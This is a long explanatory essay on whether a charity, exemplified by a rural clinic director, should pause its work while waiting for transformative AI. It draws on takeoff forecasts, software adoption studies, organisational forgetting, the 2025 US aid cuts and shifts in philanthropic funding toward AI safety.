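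Forecasts that consider only AI ability allow for shorter periods. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance that less than a year would separate the full automation of coding from superintelligence, and a 60% chance that less than three years would. That leaves a 40% chance of three years or more, so this stage alone could well use up the 3.2 years in which waiting is worthwhile. Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its model to include the training a company must do before better software produces a better AI, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also allowed for unknown bottlenecks by assuming a 25% chance that the step from automated coding to AI that matches top experts would take at least six months. He thought this step was quite unlikely to take more than five years once AI helps make its own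 hardware. None of these figures includes the time hospitals and aid budgets would need to adjust.

At the slow end, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades. Someone has to invent a method, someone else has to build a product with it, people have to start using the product, and firms and laws may have to change before it does much good. Narayanan and Kapoor think each step has its own speed limit. Their main precedent is electricity. Electric motors made little difference to measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised work around production lines.

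They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor suspected an infection. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

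If the director waited as long as factories waited for electricity, *V* would be about 0.12. But on this view she would have little reason to pause, because she could adjust as conditions slowly changed. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve, so the leap in AI ability since they wrote does not refute it. Their argument would fail if AI could also do most of the testing, reorganising and persuading that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies.

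A long transition affects AI safety work differently. In an early analysis of what takeoff speed implies for people acting beforehand, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined a fast takeoff as one taking months, weeks or days, and a slow one as taking years or decades. They thought a slow takeoff would probably go better. Safety researchers would have time to see what kind of system they faced, which could make their work several times more valuable, and public alarm might bring in hundreds of times as much work as before.

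They concluded that people should try to make takeoff slower, but that safety researchers should prepare mainly for a fast one. Today's research may be most of what is available in a fast takeoff, whereas it will be a small part of the total in a slow one. One reader objected that fast takeoffs were too unlikely to deserve so much attention, and that whoever first shaped society's response to a slow one might have lasting influence.

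By their reasoning, it is safer to leave some safety research until later if the transition is long, because better-informed people will have years to do it. But a long transition makes waiting worse for the clinics, so a funder who supports both kinds of work can't apply one policy on waiting to the whole portfolio.

### The gap between what AI can do and what changes

Software should have one of the shortest gaps between AI's ability and its use, because AI is good at writing code and shipping it doesn't require new factories. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, to reduce the effect of hidden AI use in the comparison group. They also ran the same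 test on coding tools without AI, to check whether developers simply adopt new tools when they are about to be busy.

The gains shrank at every step towards a finished product. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. An economist at MIT Sloan reports hearing that programmers now do in minutes what used to take a day. That is compatible with these results if people still have to review the code and decide what to ship.

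Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links. A chain of work can go no faster than its slowest essential step, and AI had sped up some steps much more than others. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output at one stage and the human effort that follows. This measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other, and 0.25 is low. In a simple one-stage version of their model with equal weights on the two inputs, unlimited AI output would raise the final result by only about 26% if human effort stayed the same.

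The researchers also tracked four large app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find them. The study covers little of the software that companies write for themselves, and the researchers warn that their numbers may not apply to other fields.

The results show how easily someone can put the wrong *k* into the break-even model. AI multiplied developers' work by 2.8 when measured by coding activity, but by only 1.3 when measured by releases. With the other inputs unchanged, the first figure would justify a wait of about nine years, while the second would not justify any wait. For the director, the equivalent of a release is a patient who recovers. If AI lets her plan ten times as many clinics but the ministry still licenses them at the old rate, her *k*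 is close to 1.

Surveys of whole companies show a wider gap. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The average productivity gain was 0.29%, according to Business Standard's *AI's productivity promise remains elusive for 90% executives, study finds*. The executives expected another 1.4% over the next three years. They used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week, so they may not be the best judges of what it can do.

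The researchers finished that survey in January 2026. AI has improved a great deal since then, but using it is still difficult. In November, *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reported, based on conversations with executives, that most companies had yet to work out what to do after giving their workers AI tools.

AI companies are the exception, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest. They can reorganise their work around each new model within weeks, without a regulator's permission. A rural clinic has neither advantage. The transition could be nearly over in one industry before it has properly begun in another, so the director has to estimate *L* for health care in the places where she works.

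All this evidence comes from tools that leave the slow steps to people. Demirer and colleagues say the bottleneck could ease if AI wrote code that needed less review or took over later stages. Today's lags are therefore a fair guide to the next few years, but a much weaker guide to a world in which AI can run a whole organisation. Even in that world, patients would still need time to complete a course of treatment, and a government could still take a year to approve it.

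### How a yearly review becomes a long pause

Because nobody knows how long the wait will be, the director might pause for a year and then reconsider. Each yearly decision can be reasonable even if the pause as a whole is a mistake. Suppose that every January the best forecast is that conditions will settle in two years. On the original inputs *V* is 1.07, so she waits, and the following January she waits again for the same reason. If conditions finally settle in the tenth year, she has made a ten-year pause with a *V* of 0.68, which she would have rejected at the start. If she gives up after five years and goes back to treating patients in the old way, she has about 75% of what she began with.

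Forecasts can move back and forth by several years. In April 2025, a model from the AI Futures Project predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. Its replacement in December 2025 predicted one around 2032, largely because the forecasters had corrected how they modelled AI's effect on AI research. By November 2026, the group's forecasters expected an even more capable system in 2027. A director who reviewed her plans each time would have heard that the change was two years away, then six, then one. The forecasters published their mistakes and had good reasons for every revision, but a director who changed her plans with each one would stop and start work without finishing anything.

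The dates are also easy to misread because the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If somebody does, the wait will be longer than readers who overlooked that assumption expect.

No clear signal will mark the end of the wait. Even the start is hard to identify, and Ord compares it to walking into cloud. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people will move on to new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones. If AGI means AI that can do every economically valuable task, this new work keeps adding to what AI must be able to do, and an organisation that has promised to resume "after AGI" may never do so.

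Meanwhile the pause becomes harder to end. Restarting means hiring staff, finding buildings and asking donors for money, all of which appear in a budget. The budget doesn't show that one more year of waiting loses about 5.5% of what is left. The employees who would have argued for reopening the clinics are also the most likely to have left for other jobs.

The director's yearly review works better if she considers only the coming year. Suppose the wait has the same chance, *h*, of ending in each year if it has not ended already. By waiting another year, she loses 5.5% for certain, and she gains the 20% head start if the wait ends during that year. Waiting is then worthwhile only if 0.945 × (1 + 0.2*h*) > 1, which requires *h* to be at least 29%. If later work would do four times as much good instead of twice as much, about 4% is enough. She should also become less confident in forecasts of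 an early end each time one fails.

The director can decide how the pause will end before it begins. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that decision-makers agree in advance on an event that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. The director needs a similar marker for the end of the pause, perhaps that the health ministry has kept to its budget for a full year, and a date in case that never happens. On the original inputs, the benefits of a pause that starts in January 2027 can no longer outweigh the harm if it lasts beyond about March 2030. If the clinics reopen on that date unless someone makes a case for waiting longer, the pause can't continue just because nobody decided to end it.

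## What happens to skills and organisations when work stops?

The Rethink Priorities researchers warn that a pause can make a cause "leach expertise and resources" until nobody is left to guide it through a world that AI has changed. They don't estimate the size of this loss, and the 10% annual loss in the break-even model was a guess. Pausing for AI is too new to have a track record, so the evidence has to come from laboratories whose grants arrived late, wartime shipyards, aircraft factories, nuclear weapons programmes, and the health projects that lost American aid in 2025.

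If the clinic director closes her clinics in January, her nurses will start looking for other jobs straight away. They will take a great deal of knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which village elder has to agree to a vaccination day, or which patients stop taking their tablets once they feel better. After some months, the health ministry will send patients elsewhere and leave the clinics out of its next plan. Her donors will get used to giving to something else. Students who might have trained to work for her will choose other careers, so she will have fewer people to hire when she wants to reopen. The evidence is good for the early steps and weaker for the later ones.

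### Staff leave before the money comes back

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, usually funds a laboratory through a grant of four or five years, which the laboratory must then apply to renew. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) compares laboratories whose renewed funding arrived more than 30 days late with similar ones whose funding arrived on time. All of them won renewal, so the late ones were not simply the weaker ones. The study links university payrolls to tax records to follow everyone from professors to technicians.

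More than a fifth of grant renewals between 2005 and 2018 came late. In laboratories that depended on a single grant, a delay raised a worker's chance of having no job in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. About half of these people seem to have left the country, and most of them published less afterwards. Professors kept their jobs, while the effect on graduate students and postdoctoral researchers was twice the average.

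The three-point figure understates what laboratories lose, because it leaves out people who moved to another American employer. One laboratory head told the researchers about a technician who had already started another job by the time the money arrived. The study also covers only short gaps that ended well, and it does not measure how long the laboratories took to recover.

Delays of more than 90 days did no more harm than delays of one to three months. If clinic staff behave the same way, much of the loss comes at the start of a pause, when people don't know whether anyone will pay them next month. The break-even model spreads the loss evenly over the years, so it probably understates the loss from a short pause and overstates the loss in the later years of a long one.

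### How much does an organisation forget?

A factory that builds the same thing many times gets faster at it, but can lose that speed when production slows. Economists call this loss "organisational forgetting". Their best-known case is the American shipyards of the Second World War, which built large numbers of nearly identical cargo ships.

Estimates of how quickly shipyards lose knowledge have fallen a long way. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded that a yard's knowledge decayed by 15% to 25% a month, according to the blogger kingcnut's summary in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At that rate, a yard that stopped for a year would keep between 3% and 14% of what it had learned. The same summary gives a later estimate by Peter Thompson of 3% to 6% a month, which would leave between a half and two thirds after a year. But Thompson (2007) himself found that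 the rate "may well be zero", after using original records from the National Archives to allow for changes in what the yards were building.

Aircraft production has a similar history. Lanier Benkard's influential study of Lockheed found that the company lost much of its experience when production slowed. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes a challenge to that finding by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had worked on aircraft costs at the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas. They compared production costs before and after strikes at the two companies. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. They also showed that other problems, such as parts shortages and airlines taking parts from unfinished planes to repair their own, could explain most of the apparent forgetting.

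Despite both results, the director could still lose something by closing her clinics for a year. The strikers returned to the same factory, where the drawings and machines were still in place and supervisors and managers had kept building planes. Workers who return seem to remember most of their job, but most of the director's nurses would not return, so she should worry more about losing them than about how much they forget.

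### Knowledge that nobody can write down

If the nurses have gone for good, she has to pass their work on to strangers. Some of what the nurses knew will be in manuals and patient records. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that so much of weapons design is tacit that the world could partly "uninvent" the bomb. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, anyone who wanted a bomb later would have to reinvent much of it.

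Their best evidence comes from countries that already had the plans for the atomic bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, describes how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the first American bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave them top priority, yet they took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the original.

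These are imperfect tests. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that people who accept shortcuts could build a crude bomb fairly quickly, as South Africa did to some extent. Losing tacit knowledge therefore does the most harm where the work has to be done well. New staff could probably learn to hand out mosquito nets in a few days, but a midwife learning to recognise a dangerous labour needs somebody experienced beside her for much longer.

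### The 2025 aid cuts

On 20 January 2025 the United States paused all foreign aid for 90 days. Six weeks later it ended 83% of USAID's projects, according to *One Year Later* (Cullinan, 2026). House Oversight Democrats, who opposed the cuts, say nearly all of the agency's 16,000 staff lost their jobs, along with an estimated 280,000 contractors, partners and local workers. The Education Development Center, near Boston, lost all 19 of its USAID programmes and let more than 600 people go, according to GBH's *A year after USAID cuts, local groups say impact on humanitarian work* (2026).

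Eight days into the pause, Secretary of State Marco Rubio issued a waiver for lifesaving programmes. In *Nick Enrich testimony at SFRC global health roundtable*, the former USAID official who tried to carry it out describes guidance that kept changing and procedures that did not work. *Effects of Stop‐Work orders on HIV testing, treatment and programmes*, a study of four African countries, reports that health ministries and aid organisations laid off staff even in programmes that were free to continue, because they could not count on the money.

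Zambia had the same problem. The waiver covered HIV treatment and testing there, but *Impacts of US Bilateral Aid Disruptions on HIV Resurgence in Zambia* reports that the clinics USAID had staffed remained closed. Couriers also stopped taking patients' samples to laboratories, and even a clinic with nurses and drugs needs them to get laboratory results. PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, had paid for four fifths of the courier service, and the organisations that bought the fuel and paid the couriers had withdrawn.

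By mid-2025, few of the affected services had fully recovered. *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* reports a survey of HIV clinics and programmes in June and July 2025. Of the 76 that replied, from 32 countries, 47% said their HIV services had been disrupted since January. Only 14% of those, about 5 of 36 sites, said every disruption was over. All the sites belong to a research network, so they may be better equipped than most, and a quarter of those invited did not reply.

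Malaria programmes did much better. GiveWell (2025), a charity that researches and funds cost-effective health programmes, estimated in an April podcast that the government had reinstated about 85% of its malaria work, at least temporarily. Nearly all family planning programmes were cancelled. Contracts that provided a package of care, from malaria treatment to help for newborns, were also shutting down. GiveWell's researchers worried that they were missing a chance to save some of these contracts because they had never studied how cost-effective such packages were.

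Much of the money eventually came back. Think Global Health's *One Year Post-USAID, Global Health Funding Stuck in Limbo* describes a proposed 2026 budget that cut foreign aid by 16% but still included $5.8 billion for HIV. The ONE Campaign, which lobbies for aid, puts the reduction in the global health account at only 6%, but says the disruption still has consequences. Before budgeted money can help anyone, officials must sign contracts and tell countries what to expect. GiveWell found in April that almost no staff remained in Washington to do this, so some countries had not heard that shipments were on their way and could not plan.

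Some of the damage was also slow to appear. In GiveWell's December 2025 webinar, *Growing Needs, Shrinking Aid*, its researchers explained that health workers had been working overtime or unpaid and that countries had been using up their stocks of medicine, neither of which could last. USAID had also paid for many of the systems that counted patients and tests, and people who could have described the gaps had lost their jobs. PEPFAR's official results for 2025 came out in April 2026 and covered only the last quarter of the year. *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze on HIV Service* (Honermann, Grimsrud et al., 2026) could cover all four quarters, across 31,628 facilities, only because somebody had earlier released the data by mistake.

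Stopping work also costs money. 76 Crimes (2026) reports that an official notification listed more than $3.8 billion of uncommitted aid money as available for closing programmes, for example to settle invoices and dispose of equipment. According to the notification, the actual cost was expected to be much lower.

### What money can rebuild and what takes time

With enough money, the director could replace her drugs, vehicles and buildings within months. She could also hire experienced nurses if other employers had kept them in practice while she was away. Training new nurses takes longer, and doubling their teachers' pay would not halve the training time.

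Relationships also take time to build, and GiveWell's response to the cuts shows how much they matter. GiveWell had worked on malaria for years, so its staff knew whom to call, and those contacts told them which campaigns were about to run out of money. It had done little on HIV because the American government already funded so much of that work. GiveWell directed about $40 million in response to the cuts in 2025, but by early December it had made no new HIV grants as part of that response. Its researchers were still working out where the gaps were and which programmes were cost-effective. One of them thought in hindsight that they could have moved faster by accepting more uncertainty, so missing relationships explain only part of the delay.

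Some work also has to happen at a particular time of year. Charities give young children preventive malaria medicine during the rainy season, and must plan each campaign well ahead. In early 2025, several of them did not know whether American funding would arrive, and they did not want to spend their reserves on campaigns that might never happen. GiveWell (2025) paid for the planning, and the same money would have bought very little a few months later. In a December podcast, its research director said that a couple of hundred thousand dollars had kept campaigns in six countries ready to start on time, and that GiveWell had not needed to pay for all of the campaigns themselves.

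Whether donors come back is harder to measure. Someone GBH interviewed recalled that, a year earlier, people had assumed other donors would fill part of the gap. They have not, and governments now judge aid more by domestic politics and what they get in return. This gives a charity some reason to doubt that its old supporters will return, although governments that cut their own budgets differ from private donors who find another cause.

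The missing recruits may take longest to replace. If nobody starts training as a clinic nurse during a five-year pause, none of the director's new nurses will have more than five years' experience five years after reopening. She can compete for nurses who trained before the pause, but if every clinic needs them, higher pay will only move them between clinics. Tham and colleagues suggest that delays may also discourage people who have not yet chosen a career in science, though they did not test this.

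### Could AI make restarting cheap?

Someone who expects powerful AI might reply that none of this matters much. Before closing, the director could have an AI system interview every nurse, record consultations with the patients' consent, and turn the interviews and recordings into a training course. Later systems might do the planning, the accounts and much of the diagnosis. The director would then need far fewer experienced people when she reopened.

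The nearest historical comparison is the software that weapons designers use. By the mid-1990s, American laboratories were calculating how a bomb would behave with programs of up to a million lines, run on the world's most powerful supercomputers. The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that human judgement was still needed. But experts have an interest in believing that their judgement is needed, and those programs only did calculations. An AI that can watch thousands of consultations and practise on simulated patients might learn much of what the nurses can't explain.

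AI would help least with losses outside the clinic. A ministry that has given the director's district to another provider will not return it to her just because her records are in good order, and patients who had to find care elsewhere may not trust a clinic that has already closed once. An AI can also learn only from what somebody recorded before the staff left. Even with Fuchs's detailed description, Soviet bomb designers still had problems to solve and had to develop the missing skills themselves.

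AI that can run most of a clinic would arrive with the transition or after it. The director might also want to reopen before then, because the transition is now forecast to come later or an epidemic has broken out, and she would have to restart with human staff.

She can test part of the idea now by giving one new nurse the records and an AI assistant, training another beside an experienced colleague, and comparing how long each takes to work safely alone. If the first is ready as soon as the second, she has much less reason to pay people through a pause. Until she knows, it makes sense to keep some of them in case the records and AI aren't enough.

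### Keeping a core team

The director could keep a few experienced people and one clinic instead of closing completely. Evidence from NIH grants offers some support for this. Tham and colleagues found that late funding had no measurable effect on employment or pay in laboratories with at least one other major NIH grant. These laboratories could use the other grant to keep paying people until the late one resumed.

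Keeping a core team could shorten the time needed to rebuild the staff. Suppose the clinics need 20 nurses, and each experienced nurse can train one newcomer a year, who can then train others. A core of four becomes eight after a year and 16 after two, and reaches 20 early in the third year. A core of ten reaches 20 in one year. A single nurse would need more than four years and might resign before then.

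Four nurses cost a fifth of the old payroll, so keeping them for five years would cost the director as much as one year of the full payroll. If they keep treating patients, most of that money still pays for care, and she has in effect postponed four fifths of her work. She would get much less for the same money if they only maintained files and attended meetings.

Real work also keeps the team competent. During the aircraft strikes, the supervisors kept their knowledge of production because they were on the line building planes. American weapons designers have found it harder to stay competent since their government stopped nuclear tests. The laboratories had plenty of staff and money, but their newest designers could not test weapons to find out whether they were right. Gusterson (2005) describes how the designers who stayed tried to train these successors through simulations. Even a new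 glue in an ageing warhead could leave a design team unsure whether the weapon would still work.

A core team also ages. MacKenzie and Spinardi counted no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers in the United States, and that number was falling fast as people retired. A director who expects a long pause therefore has to keep recruiting at a low rate, so the core costs more than four salaries. She should also choose the people whose skills or relationships would be hardest to replace. These are probably the nurse who trains the others and whoever the ministry trusts, even if neither treats the most patients.

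GiveWell found that during the aid freeze, larger organisations and those whose donors let them move money around could put some programmes into hibernation. Most organisations that depended on USAID could not, because its contracts had left them with few reserves. A charity that wants this option has to build up flexible funds before it pauses.

### How far the cases apply to a planned pause

A careful director would probably lose less than organisations lost in the aid cuts, which came without warning and under rules that changed from week to week. She could give her staff six months' notice, transfer her patients to another clinic, and agree with the ministry on how she might return. She could also finish what she had promised. Center for Global Development researchers, for example, listed terminated vaccine projects in need of restarting that would have served about 529,000 children in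 Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire between May 2025 and June 2026. By the end of a long pause, many of those children would have been past the usual age for their vaccines.

In other ways the director would be worse off than the people in these cases. The strikes were short and the laboratories got their money back, but nobody knows when the transition will end, so she can't tell her nurses when she will need them again. Advance notice helps them find other jobs, but it gives them no reason to stay available.

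None of these cases gives a yearly rate of loss that she could confidently use in the break-even model. It may be more realistic to think of a restart as adding a fixed delay, however long the pause lasts. Her original plan allowed two years for hiring, training and construction. If she keeps the buildings but loses the staff, she might need one of those years again, so a one-year pause would mean losing about two years of treatment, and a five-year pause about six.

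GiveWell also chose to pause some of its own work during the crisis. Early in 2025 it stopped investigating a set of mosquito-net campaigns that might have reached 2 million young children, so its staff could prepare for larger gaps that the cuts might open. Many of those gaps never appeared because the American money returned, and the net campaigns will now happen later than they could have. GiveWell still thinks it made the right choice given what it knew at the time. It kept its staff and relationships throughout, so the delay was its only loss.

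A pause also does more harm when other organisations pause at the same time. If the director closes her clinic while others stay open, most of her nurses will probably move to clinics nearby, where they can still treat the district's patients, and she may be able to hire some of them back. In 2025 so many employers closed at once that staff often had nowhere else to go. Charities that follow the same AI forecasts could easily decide to wait in the same year, and their staff would then face a job market much more like that of 2025.

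## Is AI drawing people and money away from other causes?

The clinic director could lose staff and donors to AI even if she never pauses her own work. Her operations manager might take a better-paid job at an AI safety organisation, and a donor who used to pay for vaccines might decide that AI comes first. But AI has also made some people rich enough to pay for many clinics. So far, grants for AI safety have grown fastest, but budgets for global health have grown too. There is much less evidence on whether AI is drawing people away from other causes.

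### Where the grants have gone

The clearest figures come from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a funder started by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It supports AI safety, global health and animal welfare, so changes in its budgets show how one group of donors weighs these causes against each other.

According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its grants for biosecurity (defences against pandemics and biological weapons) rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million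 so far in 2026.

Coefficient Giving itself did not foresee this growth. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published in March, warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026 because some staff would be busy helping to start new organisations. Some of the 2026 commitments cover several years, such as $68 million over three years for the research company Epoch AI, so spending that year will be lower than the total suggests.

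Other causes now get a smaller share of Coefficient Giving's money, but the total has grown enough that they receive more than before. Its total giving grew by over 50% in 2025, to more than $1 billion. AI's share was about a quarter in 2024 and a third in 2025, and will probably be around half in 2026. Everything else received roughly $650 million in 2025 and will receive at least $1.15 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure includes only biosecurity and the $1 billion promised in Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). It leaves out animal welfare, whose budget is also growing.

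This money is increasing the grants made by GiveWell, the charity that receives it. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell made $418 million of grants in 2025, passed $400 million for 2026 by the middle of the year, and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion for the full year.

Some people think money spent on mosquito nets should have gone to AI safety instead. On an effective altruism forum, Dalva called Coefficient's GiveWell commitment a bad decision, arguing that the money would do more good over ten years in fields such as AI and biosecurity. Others replied that Coefficient had far more to give, and one quoted Moskovitz saying that budgets were "surging" across all categories. Dalva became much less opposed after hearing that the health money might not have come out of the other budgets. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander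 Berger, says in his March letter that some decisions between funds remain zero-sum, so the growth has reduced the conflict but not ended it.

AI has also made health charities' funding depend on the fortunes of AI companies. The forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* argues that AI wealth and early AI forecasts now determine the budgets for bed nets and vitamin A. A malaria programme could lose money simply because AI shares collapsed.

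Less is known about whether AI is drawing people and money away from work on catastrophic risks unrelated to it. One commenter says that funding for these risks has fallen sharply. Coefficient's biosecurity grants increased, but worry about AI-designed pathogens is one reason people now fund biosecurity, and these grants are not evidence about funding for work on nuclear war. Effective altruists did give nuclear security a lower priority in a 2024 survey than they had in 2020.

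### How much AI wealth might reach other causes

In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, published a widely read estimate of how much charitable giving AI fortunes might produce. She expected the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create about $370 billion of charitable assets, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). If the owners gave away 10% of these assets each year, charities would receive roughly $40 billion annually, which is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends but less than a tenth of all charitable giving in the United States.

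Berger and Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, tested the estimate in a public discussion that Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* records. Berger put the assets at perhaps $400 billion and thought 10% a year was plausible, though he stressed that both numbers were highly uncertain. Reich replied that the wealthy have usually given about 1% to 1.5% a year, despite earlier public campaigns to make them give more. The choice of rate changes the result enormously:

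| Share given each year | Where the rate comes from | Yearly giving from $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 1.5% | Past giving by the wealthy | $4 billion to $6 billion |
| 5% | Legal minimum for American private foundations | $20 billion |
| 10% | Ransohoff's assumption | $40 billion |
| 15% to 20% | Reported average for donor-advised funds | $60 billion to $80 billion |

A donor-advised fund is an account that gives donors immediate tax relief and lets them choose the charities later. The law sets no minimum payout, and the averages don't show that some donors leave their money there for life. The lowest rate in the table may be unfair to the new donors, since it appears to describe giving from total wealth rather than from money already set aside for charity. Still, Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, would not "bet the farm" on the estimate, given the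 record of earlier promises such as the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires pledged to give away most of their fortunes.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, calculated that the company's charitable commitments were worth about $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November, $12 billion less than four days earlier. These commitments consist of a company fund holding 5% of the shares, stock that employees have pledged, and stock the company adds to match those pledges, in some cases three to one. The seven founders have separately promised 80% of their shares, worth about $112 billion at the offer price. The company's filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable.

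Very little of this money can reach charities soon. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. The founders may have to wait until late 2027 for most of theirs, and the company fund has not announced a timetable. A charity that loses a donor to AI safety in January therefore can't rely on those shares to pay its staff in the meantime.

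No one knows how much the new donors will give to health or animals, either. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) treats future funding for global health and wellbeing as the product of three very uncertain values: what the assets are worth, how much of them will go to charity soon, and how much of that will go to the field. Anthropic's first gifts show how widely the money could be spread. The company has promised $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs and $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, starting with a food bank, a homeless shelter and a firefighters' toy programme.

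For global health, even the optimistic estimate is small compared with the aid governments have cut. Berger puts the American aid cuts of 2025 at roughly $40 billion a year. If the new donors gave away $40 billion a year and a tenth of it went to global health, they would replace a tenth of the cuts. GiveWell's expected growth this year, about $600 million, would replace around 1.5%.

Animal advocacy is small enough that the same money could make a large difference to it. In *Preparing the Animal Movement for AGI*, Kankyoku (2026) puts the movement's worldwide budget at about $300 million a year and thinks the movement may no longer be short of money. One percent of $40 billion would more than double that budget. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, told the Associated Press that he expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal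 advocacy. But he has made contact with only a couple of Anthropic employees, and he says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

### Who is short of people?

80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good with their careers, and for years it covered many causes. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the organisation would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. Its job board would still list other jobs, but with a higher bar for including them. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that other causes would be more neglected as a result, and referred readers to smaller organisations such as Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good. One critic replied that such groups could not quickly replace an adviser with thirteen years of experience and a trusted name.

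80,000 Hours has since moved further in the same direction, and now calls the dangers of advanced AI the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin" (80,000 Hours, 2026). According to Koehler (2026), it recently grew to 50 staff and was advertising jobs at $90,000 to $253,000 a year.

There seems to be no public count of how many people have left other causes for AI. The moves that funders have mentioned don't all go in one direction:

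- The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen away from Coefficient to lead its work on using AI against disease. He changed employers but still works on health.
- Justin Sandefur left the Center for Global Development to run Coefficient's new fund for economic growth in poorer countries.
- A $10 million grant is helping Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal, set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Few of them would otherwise have worked for a health charity.

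Surveys show what people think is important, which is only a rough guide to where they work. When about 1,850 effective altruists rated causes in 2024, 35% called AI risk a top priority and 30% said the same of global health and poverty. Support for work on AI risk had risen since 2022, as had support for animal welfare. The people most involved in the movement wanted 39% of its resources to go to long-term causes, which include AI risk, and 30% to helping people in the near term. Less involved people wanted 30% for long-term causes and 46% for near-term help. If the most involved people are also the most likely to take jobs in the movement, AI will attract a larger share of its workers than the overall averages suggest. The survey was also done before late 2026, when forecasts of transformative AI moved much earlier.

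Neither AI safety nor animal advocacy seems short of beginners. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, has grown from five fellows to around 100 at a time, but still admits only 4% to 7% of applicants. Mee, who works at Animal Advocacy Careers, says farmed animal advocacy has too few jobs for the talented people who want them. If several beginners leave animal advocacy for AI, others can take their place.

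People who can run projects are in short supply. Coefficient says AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its growth depends mainly on staff time. In global health, it doubts whether enough leaders have concrete plans to spend the new money well. It is therefore offering between $200,000 and $10 million to people who want to develop a new fund, partly to give them time to find someone to lead it. Animal advocacy could soon have the same problem. If its budget doubled, it would create the jobs Mee finds missing, but most applicants would have no experience managing a campaign.

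High pay in AI safety makes it harder for other causes to compete for staff. Berger says some of the people Coefficient tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. Coefficient won't match that, but it has been considering higher pay for its own staff and encourages its AI grantees to raise salaries. Health charities may then have to raise salaries too, or lose people whose skills are useful in any field. AI safety organisations are unlikely to make offers to the director's nurses, but they might make them to her finance manager, her recruiter and the person who negotiates with the ministry.

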